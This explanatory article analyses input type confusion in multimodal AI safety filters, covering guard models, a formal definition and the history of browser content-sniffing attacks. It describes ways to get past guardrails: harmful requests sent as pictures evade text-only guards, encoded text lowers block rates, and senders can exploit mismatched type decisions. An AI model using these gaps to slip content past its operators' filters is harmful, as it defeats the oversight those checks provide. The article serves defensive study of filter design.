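# Input type confusion in multimodal AI safety filters

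## How a multimodal safety filter decides what to check

A multimodal AI system accepts more than one kind of input. A user of a chat assistant can type a question, attach a photograph, upload a PDF or speak into a microphone, and a single model may handle all of it. Operators usually place a safety filter in front of the model, a set of components that examines each input and blocks or flags whatever the operator's policy forbids. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters, which the industry also calls guardrails, as a layer outside the model that an operator can update or replace without retraining the model.

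The filter has to identify an input's type before it can judge the input. For example, a program built to find threats in written text cannot usefully process the bytes of a photograph, and a program that recognises violent pictures cannot judge a voice recording. Identifying the type takes a few milliseconds, and the later checks depend on the result.

### Modality and format

Modality is the kind of content a model takes in, such as text, image, audio or video. Format is the set of rules for arranging and reading the bytes, such as PNG for images or PDF for documents. People often confuse the two because in simple cases the format determines the modality. For example, a PNG file holds an image.

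A filter needs a file's format to decode it and the modality of its content to pick a checker, the component that judges whether content is acceptable. The format alone does not always determine the modality. A PDF can contain typed text, photographs, and scanned pages, which a person can read as text but a computer stores as images. A video file usually has a soundtrack, and a checker that examines only the frames will miss any speech in it. The same sentence can also arrive as typed characters, a photograph of a printed page, or a recording of someone reading aloud.

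### One invoice, from upload to answer

Suppose an office worker photographs a paper invoice, attaches the picture to a chat message and asks what total is due. The service receives the typed question, the bytes of the picture, probably a file name, and a label declaring the picture's type. The label is usually a MIME type, a standard name for a format such as image/jpeg. NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data*, a tutorial for the company's guardrail software, shows a message in which one part holds the text and another holds the encoded image with the label image/jpeg in front of it. The client program writes that label before anything on the receiving side has examined the picture.

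The filter then uses the label, name and bytes to classify the file as a "JPEG image", sometimes with a confidence score. This is correct, but it omits that the picture consists almost entirely of words, which is the most useful fact about it.

The filter's router uses that short answer to choose which checkers run. For the invoice, it would probably send the picture to an image checker and the question to a text checker. According to the project page for *Magika*, Google's file type detector, the company uses it to send hundreds of billions of Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing files a week to the appropriate security and content policy scanners. Some filters skip routing. The configuration in NVIDIA's tutorial, for example, sends the whole message to one vision model.

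Only the checker examines the content. In NVIDIA's example, it is a general vision-language model that receives the text, the image and a written policy with 13 categories of unsafe content. It must answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and list any violated categories on the second. Such a model can read the invoice. Narrower checkers would also pass the invoice, but with less evidence that it is safe, because the text checker would have judged only the question about the total, and an image checker trained on nudity and violence might not have read the printed words.

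Software has to convert a JPEG file into a grid of pixels before a model can process it, and the grid is often smaller than the one the camera produced. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which is a checker that is itself a trained model, and capped its images at about 1.6 million pixels. At that limit, a 12-megapixel phone photograph would lose roughly seven eighths of its pixels, and small print on an invoice might become illegible. They cut video to one frame per second and at most 128 frames. For audio, they note that the conventional pipeline transcribes speech and gives the transcript to a text checker, so tone of voice and background sound are lost. Conversion can happen twice, once for the checker and once for the model behind the filter, and the two conversions need not match.

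The consumer is the model, tool or program that finally uses the input. Here it is the chat model, which receives the pixels and the question and replies with the total. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the same Llama model is both checker and consumer, so both work from the same image part. Elsewhere, the checker and consumer are often different programs with different decoders. Input type confusion means that the consumer may read the input as a type the filter did not check it as.

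### Four grounds for deciding the type

No part of a file reliably identifies its format. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Google's file type detector, explains that type detection exists because the usual indicators can go missing when someone copies or transmits a file, and because a sender can forge them.

Relying on the declared type takes the least computation, since the filter only has to read a label. But the sender's software writes that label, and nothing guarantees that it matches the bytes that follow. Whoever names a file also chooses its extension, such as ".jpg". Because renaming a file doesn't change its contents, Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), all of the security company CrowdStrike, treat renaming as a simple form of evasion in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* and argue that security tools should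 work from the contents.

Opening bytes are harder to get wrong by accident. Many formats begin with a fixed sequence, known as magic bytes, and detection tools keep a list of these signatures. The Unix utility "file" works this way and takes about 0.75 milliseconds per file in Fratantonio and colleagues' tests. A match doesn't prove the file's type, because an ordinary text file can start with the same two letters as every Windows program. Source code and configuration files mostly have no magic bytes, so the tools fall back on patterns of typical wording, which break easily. Fratantonio and colleagues show a line of JavaScript that "file" labels as plain text until someone removes the spaces around an equals sign. Nandan and colleagues consider signatures of this kind unsuitable for security work because an adversary can change the bytes.

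The newest way to determine an input's type is a learned classifier, a small neural network that infers the type from patterns in the content. One such classifier, Magika, takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and returns the most probable type. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the first version on 24 million files of 113 types. On 1.2 million test files, it reached an average F1 score of 99%, against 88% for the best older tool (F1 combines the share of a tool's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds). The current version covers more than 200 types and returns a generic label such as "Unknown binary data" when its confidence falls below a threshold set for each type. The router then needs a rule for handling files of unknown type, and the choice of rule affects safety.

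The 99% score applies to ordinary files, not files built to mislead a detector. Fratantonio and colleagues gathered samples from VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, and left out any file that an antivirus engine had flagged, because malicious files are more likely to have disguised types. This was a reasonable way to get clean training labels. The test set also gave nearly every type equal weight, so the error rate on real traffic will depend on the mix of files a service receives.

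A type detector also has to be fast. Nandan and colleagues put the limit at a few milliseconds per file, because longer delays may annoy users and administrators into switching the feature off. Their own classifier handles only text formats and reads at most the first and last four kilobytes of a file. Magika also infers a file's type from a small part of it.

The sender supplies the evidence of an input's type, whether the filter checks the declared type, the file extension, the opening bytes, or a classifier's output. Relying on the declared type or extension in effect lets the sender choose the type as well, while the operator at least chooses the rule for determining it from opening bytes or with a classifier.

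### Separate checkers behind a router

In the older design, each checker handles one modality or a fixed pair, and a router directs inputs to the checkers. Nguyen and colleagues describe Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety as offering one service for text and another for images. Most guard models available in 2026 are still limited to one modality or a fixed pair. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, groups its guards by the inputs they accept: text only, text and images, video, or everything.

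In the same benchmark, text-only guards received only the text, even on tasks that included an image or a video. Text-and-image guards also received only the text on tasks that paired text with video, so they judged those tasks without the video. Zhu and colleagues discarded less of the input when they compared GuardReasoner-Omni with image guards. They took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, had the image guard judge each one, and flagged the video if any frame was flagged. This method catches a harmful picture, but it is much less likely to catch harm that lies in the order of events, and it ignores the sound.

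Separate text and image checkers can also miss a risk that appears only when the inputs are combined. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the text "I want to fly" beside a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Together they suggest a risk of suicide, but a checker that sees only the text or only the picture has no reason to object.

### One guard model for every modality

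Examples like the rooftop one are the main argument for a unified guard, a single model that takes in every modality and gives one verdict. One such model, OmniGuard, was released in December 2025 and covers text, images, video and audio. Its versions, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, are both built on Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba that already accepts all four modalities. OmniGuard labels each input safe or unsafe, lists the policy categories violated, and gives a written explanation.

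Zhu and colleagues trained OmniGuard on more than 210,000 samples. Existing safety datasets supplied the inputs and labels but not the explanations, so the team used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of larger ones. They gave each sample and its correct label to a larger teacher model, which wrote the explanation. One teacher handled text, another images and video, and a third audio. They then trained OmniGuard to reproduce the verdict, the categories and the explanation, adding together a separate error term for each. Audio data was scarce, and the team made 10,000 of the clips by running written prompts through a speech synthesiser.

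GuardReasoner-Omni came from a different group that includes researchers at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The first version covered text, images and video, with 148,000 training samples and models of 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The revised version adds audio, uses 181,000 samples, and has 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models that also start from Qwen2.5-Omni. GuardReasoner-Omni checks a user's request and the assistant's response together and gives a verdict on each.

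Its training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by larger teacher models. A judge model audits that reasoning, the teacher revises the faulty steps, and Zhu and colleagues discard any sample that still fails after three attempts. The second stage is reinforcement learning on hard cases only. The team sampled eight answers to each training input and kept the inputs on which the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The reward for an answer is

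R = F × (A − P)

where F is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it does not. A gives half a point for a correct verdict on the request and half a point for a correct verdict on the response. P is a penalty for length, and it applies only when both verdicts are right:

P = 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250)

for an answer of L tokens (word fragments) with L above 250, and zero for anything shorter. A fully correct answer of 500 tokens therefore scores about 0.70. Since P can never exceed 0.4, a long correct answer always beats one that is only half right, and the model has no reason to save words at the expense of accuracy. In the 3-billion-parameter model the average answer fell from 278 tokens to 177.

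A system with a unified guard still has to decide the type of each input. Zhu, Wen and colleagues define an OmniGuard input as some combination of text, image, video and audio, and the template they gave the teacher models has a separate slot for each, so some software must decide which bytes go into which slot. A unified guard mainly removes the router's choice among checkers. It also makes it possible to judge combinations of modalities, though Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, found that current unified guards still often miss harmful intent concealed across modalities.

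### Why operators keep separate checkers

Cost is the plainest reason to sort inputs before checking them. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes moderation for a video platform that receives hundreds of millions of new videos a day, and calls running multimodal models on all of them "prohibitively expensive". It proposes a lightweight router that discards low-risk videos and passes only suspicious ones to the large model. That router sorts by risk, not by type, but cost is also a reason to sort by type. Fratantonio and colleagues give the same reason for routing files in malware scanning, where specialised scanners for programs, scripts or PDFs use too many resources to run on every sample.

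OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both write out their reasoning. The OmniGuard team acknowledges that this makes their model slower than a lightweight classifier, which matters most when a person is waiting. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) measured the difference in speed for guards that read text and images. A 2-billion-parameter guard that gives its verdict in a single pass was about 150 times faster than a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons first, and slightly better at judging responses. The reasoning guard was still better at judging requests, which is the job of an input filter. Na's result is a stronger argument against written reasoning than against unified guards, because a unified guard doesn't have to write out its reasoning. For example, MultiGuard, one of the guards that Wang and colleagues tested, is a light classifier on top of a multimodal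 model's internal representations.

Operators also have checkers that already work. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a small text-only checker that runs on the Singapore government's AI Guardian platform, where any text-based service can call it. It handles local slang and acronyms that commercial moderation tools miss. A team that adds image uploads to such a service can keep the text checker and add an image checker, but then needs a router to choose between them.

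## What input type confusion is, and what it is not

Many inputs contain both text and images, so a router that must choose either a text checker or an image checker can leave part of an input unchecked. Input type confusion is a failure of this kind and can be defined with two sets.

### The definition

For an input x, let F(x) be the set of types under which the filter checked x. Let C(x) be the set of types under which the consumer may read x. Input type confusion exists when C(x) contains a type that F(x) lacks:

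C(x) \ F(x) ≠ ∅

The left side is the set of readings that are open to the consumer and that no checker covered.

F(x) includes a type only if a checker that can read that type received the content in that form. Giving a text checker the caption of a photograph does not put "image" in F(x). C(x) includes every type the consumer may read the content as, because the filter has to decide before the consumer acts. If F(x) contains a type that C(x) lacks, the extra check is unnecessary and may cause a false alarm, but it leaves nothing unchecked.

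The definition requires neither an attacker nor harmful content. A holiday photograph can meet the condition.

### An ordinary PDF

Suppose an employee uploads a sales report as a PDF containing typed paragraphs, a chart and a photograph of a whiteboard. The filter extracts the typed text and gives it to a text checker, so F(x) = {text}.

The model may receive more than that. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the system converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives Claude both. C(x) is therefore {text, image}, and the unchecked reading is the image, so the handwriting on the whiteboard reaches the model unchecked. Nobody forged a label or built an unusual file, and the router may have correctly identified the file as a PDF.

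The same report can have a different C(x) if the employee saves it in another format. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* documentation, vision models receive both text and page images from a PDF, but only text from Word and PowerPoint files, without the embedded pictures and charts. A text check would therefore cover the Word version of the report but miss the page images in the PDF version. OpenAI advises users who want to keep their charts to convert the file to PDF first, which adds images to C(x).

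A setting can have the same effect. An earlier version of Anthropic's page described an interface on Amazon's Bedrock platform that gave Claude only the text of a PDF unless the developer turned on citations. With citations on, Claude also received the page images, and a three-page PDF used about 7,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A developer who turned on citations would have enlarged C(x) without changing the filter. To work out C(x), an operator needs to know the model, the interface and its settings as well as the file.

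### A special case of interpretation conflict

In software security, the wider problem is called an interpretation conflict. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists it in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. *CWE-436* defines it as a case in which one product handles inputs or steps differently from another, and acts wrongly because it has a false picture of the other's state. According to the entry, this weakness generally occurs in proxies, firewalls, antivirus software and other intermediaries that control traffic based on how they expect a client or server to behave. A safety filter is one such intermediary. In the sales report example, it passes the PDF on as if the model would read only the text.

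MITRE places interpretation conflict under a broader heading for bad interactions between components that each behave correctly. In the example too, the text extractor and text checker both work, and the model reads the pages as its documentation describes. An operator who tested each component separately would find no fault.

Input type confusion is a kind of interpretation conflict in which two systems treat the same input as different types. In one of MITRE's examples, a content management system accepted uploads with GIF or JPG file extensions, and Internet Explorer displayed any that contained HTML as web pages. Another of MITRE's examples, in which an antivirus product and email programs handled unusual spacing in message headers differently, is not input type confusion because the difference did not concern the input's type.

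### Similar failures

A coverage gap occurs when the filter identifies the input type correctly but none of the checkers that ran can read that modality. It also meets the set condition, so it is, strictly speaking, a special case of input type confusion. It has a separate name because it needs a different fix. An operator closes the gap by adding a checker or turning one on, and better type detection would not help.

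Coverage gaps can come from a product's design or its configuration. The AWS documentation page *Concepts* describes a guardrail interface that accepts only text, so F(x) can never contain anything else. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) says that customers of AWS's main guardrail product can choose whether to apply its filters to images or to text. An operator who chose text and later let users attach pictures would have a coverage gap even if every picture were labeled correctly.

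Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured a coverage gap directly. They sent 100 harmful requests as typed text and then as pictures of the same words, each with the same typed placeholder. One text-only guard model blocked all 100 typed requests and another blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures. The two models also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures, so their output on pictures did not depend on the content. Zhang and colleagues call this blindness rather than inaccuracy, because the test software removed the picture before calling the guard. A multimodal guard blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form.

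In a parsing disagreement, the filter and the consumer agree on the type but extract different content, so F(x) and C(x) can be identical. For example, both programs may treat a file as a PDF but find different text in it, or treat it as an image but resize it differently. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith first model the problem as two parsers (programs that work out a file's structure) that accept the same valid input but build different parse trees from it. They later revise the model because parsers also accept malformed inputs and may differ over those.

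Momot, Bratus and colleagues use "parser differential" more broadly, for any case in which components of a system interpret the same input differently, which would include disagreements about type. Jana and Shmatikov, however, in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, distinguish "chameleon" attacks, which exploit errors about a file's type, from "werewolf" attacks, which exploit differences in parsing.

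An input can also change after the filter has checked it. MITRE's *CWE-367* calls this weakness time-of-check time-of-use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces accept a web address in place of an uploaded document. If a filter downloaded the document to check it and the interface downloaded it again later, the two copies might differ. Among other measures, MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check. Locking does not prevent input type confusion, in which the bytes stay the same but two programs read them differently.

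Programmers usually mean something else by "type confusion". MITRE's *CWE-843* describes a program that sets up a resource, such as a variable, as one type and later accesses it as an incompatible type. For instance, the program might treat a stored number as the address of some text. This can crash the program or let an attacker read memory or run code. The error happens inside one program, whereas input type confusion is a mismatch between a filter and a consumer that may both be free of memory errors. In October 2026 MITRE removed "Type Confusion" from the entry's title and kept it as an alternate term.

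Adversarial perturbation means making small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, so that a model misjudges it. If someone alters a violent picture and the image checker passes it, the right checker ran and gave the wrong answer. "Image" is in F(x), so this is not input type confusion. However, a perturbation can cause input type confusion if it misleads the classifier that determines a file's type.

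Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page, in the hope that the model will follow them. AWS lists it among the things its text checks look for. The term describes what the content is meant to do, regardless of how the filter classified it. An injected instruction can be in plain text that a text checker examined and passed, and unchecked page images can contain other kinds of harmful content.

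### Four hard cases

A photographed page of text can fall into any of several categories, depending on how the system handles it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the words arrived in an image and the guard could read only text, so the failure was a coverage gap. If an image checker runs but cannot read, as might happen with the invoice, F(x) and C(x) are both {image}. This does not meet the definition of input type confusion, even though no checker has judged the words, and is more naturally called a weakness of the checker. If the service instead extracts the words with optical character recognition and gives them to the model as text, C(x) includes text, so checking only the image is a case of input type confusion.

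SVG is easier to classify. An SVG file stores a picture as written drawing instructions, which a program can legitimately read as text or draw as a picture. If the filter checks the text and the consumer draws the picture, or the other way round, that is input type confusion. One check cannot replace the other, because the picture can show words that the instructions do not spell out.

A video with a soundtrack is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a type. If "video" means frames and sound together, a filter that examined only the frames might still record the video as checked, and F(x) would appear to match C(x). Listing frames and sound separately reveals the mismatch, since F(x) is then {frames} and C(x) is {frames, sound}. The mismatch is a coverage gap if the filter detected the soundtrack but had no audio checker, and input type confusion if the label "video"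 led the router to treat the file as pictures alone. If the model ignores the sound, it processes nothing that the filter left unchecked.

The last case is encoded data in a text field. Software often writes a file's bytes as letters and digits to send them as text, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces both accept PDFs in this form, in a field meant for files. If a similar string arrives in a text field, the filter will probably check it as text. Input type confusion occurs if the consumer then decodes the string into a picture, but not if the consumer is a language model that reads it only as text, because F(x) and C(x) then match.

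A checker can still misclassify text when the sets match. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmful requests that they had rewritten as encoded text. One guard blocked 98 of every 100 original requests but only 28 to 30 of every 100 encoded ones. Both versions were text, so these misses were classification errors.

### Where the definition strains

The photographed page and the video both show that whether a failure counts as input type confusion depends on how finely an operator divides types. If "picture of words" were its own type, an image checker that cannot read would leave it out of F(x), and the failure would count as input type confusion instead of a weakness in the checker. A workable rule is to separate two kinds of content whenever a checker in use can read one but not the other. The list of types then depends on the checkers, so an operator would have to revise it after replacing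 a checker.

The word "may" in the definition of C(x) also needs a limit. An AI agent that can run code could in principle open a file as almost any type, so C(x) would contain nearly every type. The definition is useful only if C(x) is restricted to the types that the installed software and its settings allow. If an agent can install software itself, C(x) remains uncertain even with that restriction.

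The two sets do not always show the cause. In the sales report example, neither set depends on whether the operator overlooked the page images or knew about them but had no image checker. An outside tester who can only send files and observe the answers may be unable to distinguish input type confusion from a coverage gap.

The definition also treats each input type separately. In OmniGuard's rooftop example, the two sets match if text and images have separate checkers, but neither checker assesses the combined risk.

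### Five premises from confusion to harm

Most inputs that meet the definition are harmless. The argument that input type confusion creates a safety risk needs five premises, and all of them have to be true of the same input:

1. The filter chooses checkers by type.
2. The sender can influence that choice, or the input allows several readings.
3. The consumer may use a reading that the filter did not check.
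4. The skipped checker would have caught what the others miss.
5. Nothing later stops the harm.

The first premise describes any filter that routes by type. According to Jana and Shmatikov, antivirus scanners also infer a file's type, then use it to parse the file and choose which virus signatures to look for. The premise is false if every checker runs on every input, or if one guard model receives the whole message, as in NVIDIA's tutorial. It is also false if the filter only ever runs a text checker. Such a filter can still let harm through, as the last three premises are enough to show, but the cause is a coverage gap.

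Only one of the second premise's two parts involves a sender who influences the filter. The employee with the sales report did nothing unusual, but a PDF can be read in more than one way. The premise is false only if the sender has no control over the type decision and the input has a single reading. A filter could come close to meeting both conditions by ignoring the declared type and converting every input into a format that programs can read in only one way.

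The third premise is false if the consumer can use only what the filter checked. For example, a filter could pass on the text it extracted from a PDF and withhold the original file, so the model would have no page images to read. The premise is also false if the consumer's settings rule out the unchecked reading, but only until someone changes those settings.

The fourth premise is probably false for many ordinary documents. If a PDF consists of typed paragraphs, its page images show the same words as the extracted text, which the text checker has already judged. The premise is also false if the skipped checker would have missed the harmful content. To test the premise, an evaluator has to run the skipped checker on the same inputs and count what it catches that the others missed.

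The fifth premise is false if anything behind the filter prevents the harm, including the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, any checks on its output, and limits on what its tools can do. A later check helps only if something acts on the result. For example, the AWS text interface returns scores and leaves the decision to the application.

The harm from a gap in a filter's coverage can depend on the model behind the filter. With no guard in place, one model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 6% of the requests sent as pictures, and another to 60%, so the same gap would matter far more with the second model. An evaluator who counts only refusals can also overestimate the filter's contribution. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the text-only guard blocked nothing, but the model itself refused 91 of 100 requests.

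Multiplying estimates of how often each of the five premises holds in ordinary traffic would understate the risk from a deliberate sender, who can try many inputs and keep those for which the second, third and fourth premises all hold. The premises are not independent even in accidental cases. For example, a scanned document allows several readings and is also likely to contain words that a text extractor misses.

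## Content sniffing in web browsers

In the web browsers of the 2000s, the first three of the five premises were often all true. Websites sorted uploads by type, the uploader could influence the result, and the browser could read a file as a type the site had never checked for. Browser makers have since fixed most of the problem by restricting which types a browser can read a file as, which makes the third premise false.

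When a browser requests a file, the web server's response usually includes a Content-Type header, which labels the file with its MIME type. The browser uses this label to decide whether to display the file as a page, show it as a picture or offer it as a download. Many servers sent the wrong label. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, the current standard from a group run by Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft, still has a special case for old installations of the Apache web server, which labelled files of unrecognised type as plain text. Page authors often could not correct the label because it came from the server's configuration, which they could not change, according to *Mime sniffing*, a 2009 note by a developer of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome.

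Browsers handled badly labelled content by content sniffing, which means inferring a type from the bytes instead of relying on the declared type. Caballero Bayerri's doctoral thesis, *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis* (2010), gives a commercial reason why the practice spread. People preferred a browser that displayed badly labelled sites, so once one company's browser guessed types, the others had to do the same or lose users.

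### Different guesses in different browsers

For years, browsers had no clear specification for guessing a file's media type. *Media Type Sniffing* (Barth and Hickson, 2010), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how each browser's developers had to reverse-engineer the other browsers and then wrote their own algorithm.

The algorithms differed in what they examined and which file types they recognised. Fox-IT's *MIME sniffing feature or vulnerability* (2012) explains that Internet Explorer compared the first 256 bytes of a file with a list of known signatures, whatever type the server had declared. Caballero Bayerri found signatures for 32 types in Internet Explorer 7 but only 10 in Safari 3.1. According to a comment in Chromium's source code (*mime sniffer*, 2012), Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 2, Safari 3 and Opera 9 all displayed unlabelled HTML as a web page,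 but when HTML was labelled as plain text, Internet Explorer 7 still displayed a web page while Firefox 2 showed the text. Poole (2011) reported that Safari for Windows used the file extension in the web address to decide how to treat HTML labelled as plain text, until Apple fixed this in version 5.1.

The order of the tests also mattered. According to *Mime sniffing*, Internet Explorer seems to have originally tested for a few image formats and then for HTML, and Microsoft later added the PNG test after the HTML one. As a result, the browser could treat a valid PNG as a web page.

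### An image with a web page's privileges

A web page can contain scripts, which the browser runs with the authority of the site that served the page. These scripts can, for example, use the visitor's login to change account settings or send messages. An ordinary photograph can do none of this. A site that accepts uploads from strangers relies on this difference, because it can safely publish their pictures but not their web pages.

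*Content-Types Matter More Than You Think*, a post on the personal blog of Eric Lawrence, who was security lead for Internet Explorer, describes how this protection failed in stages. At first, an attacker could upload a web page under a picture's file name. Sites then required files to begin with the opening bytes of a real picture. But many formats have room for comments and other metadata, so a valid picture could also contain HTML, and some browsers displayed it as a page. Any script in the file then ran with the site's privileges for everyone who opened it. Security researchers call this a content-sniffing cross-site scripting attack.

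In the notation used above, the site's filter had F(x) = {image}, while the browser had C(x) = {image, HTML}. The site's operators could do everything they thought necessary, including sending the correct label, and still expose their visitors. The danger was greatest for honest sites. As Barth and Hickson point out, a malicious server doesn't need the browser to guess, since it can declare any type.

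*Internet Explorer facilitates Cross Site Scripting* (2007) reported that Internet Explorer guessed a file's type and ignored the declared one, and traced the complaint about this weakness to a 2004 blog post.

### Papers that could review themselves

In a 2009 study, Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song modeled the content-sniffing algorithms of four major browsers and compared the models with the upload filters of real websites. WHATWG credits the study as the origin of its current algorithm.

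Caballero Bayerri explains the comparison in terms of two true-or-false functions. M_filter(x) is true if the site's filter accepts file x as safe, and M_html(x) is true if the browser treats x as HTML. An attack is possible if some file makes both true:

M_filter(x) ∧ M_html(x)

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can look for such a file automatically.

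Building M_html was harder because the source code that guesses file types in Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1 was not public. The researchers ran each browser's own code on a sample file and recorded the conditions on the file's contents that determined the program's path. They then reversed one condition and had the solver produce a new file that would take the other branch. Repeating this for six hours from each of seven sample files gave 948 distinct paths through Internet Explorer's algorithm and 1,558 through Safari's. Of these, 8.6% of Internet Explorer's paths and 12.4% of Safari's classified the file as HTML.

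They found mismatches for both browsers. One of the filters they modelled used the signatures of the Unix utility "file", which many sites relied on through the programming language PHP. Six of the types it recognised could also pass for HTML in Internet Explorer 7, and six could in Safari 3.1, though not quite the same six. These are counts of types that could be confused, not of actual attacks. Finding no such types would also be weaker evidence than finding six, because the models cover only the paths that the software explored.

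The study's best-known example is HotCRP, a program that academic conferences use to collect and review papers. HotCRP accepted PDF and PostScript files, which it recognised by their first few characters. The solver found files of both types that Internet Explorer 7 would treat as HTML, but none that Safari would. An author could therefore submit a file that HotCRP accepted as a paper but a reviewer's browser opened as a web page. A script in the file could then submit a high score and a glowing review in the reviewer's name. The researchers confirmed the attack on their own HotCRP installation.

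HotCRP is a simple example that meets the first three premises. Its check consisted almost entirely of deciding the file's type, the author controlled the bytes used to make that decision, and the browser could interpret the file in a way that HotCRP did not check for.

Wikipedia is a less clear example. Its developers knew about the attack and, besides checking each upload's type, searched the first 1,024 bytes for HTML tags and the whole file for scripts. Caballero Bayerri reports that their list contained only 8 of the 33 tags it needed, and the researchers again bypassed the checks. If a search for tags counts as a check for HTML, F(x) did include HTML, and the failure was a weak checker rather than input type confusion. The underlying cause was much the same as in HotCRP's case, since Wikipedia's developers had to predict what browsers would guess without being able to read their algorithms.

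### Two rules for guessing safely

The simplest fix would have been for browsers to stop guessing. Song estimates in *WebBlaze*, a set of slides on the research, that this would break about 1% of HTTP responses, the messages in which servers deliver files. Caballero Bayerri gives the same figure for responses with no Content-Type, so the estimate may leave out those with a wrong one. No company wanted to accept even 1% if its competitors did not, because a page that works in Internet Explorer and fails in Firefox is, in Song's words, "Firefox's problem".

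Barth, Caballero and Song instead proposed that browsers keep guessing file types under two restrictions. One is that a guess must never raise a file's privilege. A type's privilege depends on what it can do to a visitor, so HTML, which can run scripts with the site's authority, ranks above an image. A browser may treat a file labelled PNG as a JPEG, because neither can run scripts, but it may not treat the file as HTML. The browser can follow this rule without knowing the file's true type, because it only has to compare the privilege of its guess with that of the label.

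An unlabeled file has no declared privilege to compare, so the researchers added a rule that no file opening may match both the signature of a harmless format and a signature for HTML. If a site finds a GIF signature at the start of an upload, a browser that follows the rule will not treat the file as a web page. Internet Explorer 7 broke this rule because it could identify a file as HTML from a tag that was not at the start. The WHATWG standard requires the tag to come first, apart from any leading whitespace. Malware scanners cannot rely on the same rule because some formats they handle do not keep their signature at the start of the file.

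HTML needs a shared detection rule more than most formats do. WHATWG's *IANA considerations*, part of the HTML standard, states that no sequence of bytes can uniquely identify an HTML document. Any test for HTML is therefore partly a convention, and it protects a site only if the browser uses the same test.

According to Song, Chrome adopted both rules in full and Internet Explorer 8 adopted part of the rule against raising privilege. That part covered images. Microsoft's *Introducing Internet Explorer 8.0 Security* explains that if a server declares a file to be an image, the browser will not run a script inside it. *New security features in IE8* (2008) repeats a remark from Microsoft's announcement that servers rarely deliberately label HTML as an image, so the change broke few sites.

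### The nosniff header

Plain text was a harder case than images because so many servers sent web pages labeled as plain text. Microsoft let site owners decide whether the browser should guess a response's type. In July 2008, Lawrence announced the new browser's security features in *IE8 Security Part V*, including a marker in the Content-Type header that let a site turn off guessing for a response. Server operators objected that the marker would be awkward to deploy, and by September Microsoft had replaced it with a separate header, `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff`.

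Taylor (2008) tested the header in the second beta of Internet Explorer 8 and found that it worked only in a very limited set of cases. *Mime sniffing* describes a problem that arose when developers of an internal Google web server added the header to every response. Many sites on that server sent no Content-Type, and because the header prevented Chromium from guessing the type, the browser offered their pages as downloads. Chromium's developers fixed this by treating such pages as plain text, as Internet Explorer did.

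Other sites shared Google's difficulty. Barth (2009), in a message to a standards mailing list, reported that responses with the nosniff header were 50% more likely to have a missing or incorrect Content-Type. Automatic defaults like Google's may partly explain this. The header makes browsers follow the declared type but does not make that type more accurate.

Browser makers later extended the header to scripts and stylesheets that a page loads from another address. According to Microsoft's *Reducing MIME type security risks*, Internet Explorer rejects a stylesheet sent with nosniff unless its label is text/css, and rejects a script sent with nosniff unless its label is on a list of accepted types. Lawrence's blog post says that browser makers would like to require a correct label for every script, but usage data showed that this would break too many pages.

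### The present standard

The WHATWG standard starts from the declared type and limits how far the browser's guess may depart from it. The browser reads the start of the file until it has 1,445 bytes, reaches the end of the file, or has waited a reasonable time. That many bytes is usually enough for the same file to get the same result every time. Barth and Hickson's earlier draft used 512 bytes.

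The standard treats HTML, XML and PDF as "scriptable", meaning they may contain code. The table shows which types a browser may assign to content when a site has not sent nosniff.

| Declared type | What the browser may conclude |
|---|---|
| HTML or XML | The declared type only |
| None, or a placeholder such as "unknown/unknown" | Any type in the standard's tables, including HTML, XML and PDF |
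| Plain text, in one of the exact forms that the faulty Apache versions sent | Plain text or unidentified binary data |
| An image type | The declared type or another image type |
| An audio or video type | The declared type or another audio or video type |
| Anything else | The declared type only |

A browser can guess that a file is HTML only if the file's label is missing or meaningless. If the site sends nosniff, the browser keeps any usable label. It may still guess the type of an unlabelled file, but it can't choose a type that can run scripts, so it could treat the file as an image but not as a web page.

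Under these rules, the browser treats the supposed picture from the earlier example as an image. It displays the file if the bytes match an image format; otherwise, it keeps the image label and cannot display the file. C(x) no longer contains HTML, so the third premise is false, even though the sender still controls the bytes and the site still sorts by type.

The rule has a limit with SVG files, which the standard classes as XML and therefore as scriptable, although their label begins with "image/". A site that accepts every file with an image label therefore accepts files that can carry code, and these can cause harm even when the browser doesn't guess the file type.

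### Why the repair worked

Few companies were involved. If Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft change their browsers, most web users get the change without any site having to act. Formal approval mattered much less. Barth and Hickson's IETF draft expired after its last revision in May 2011, but the algorithm remained in use through WHATWG and the browsers.

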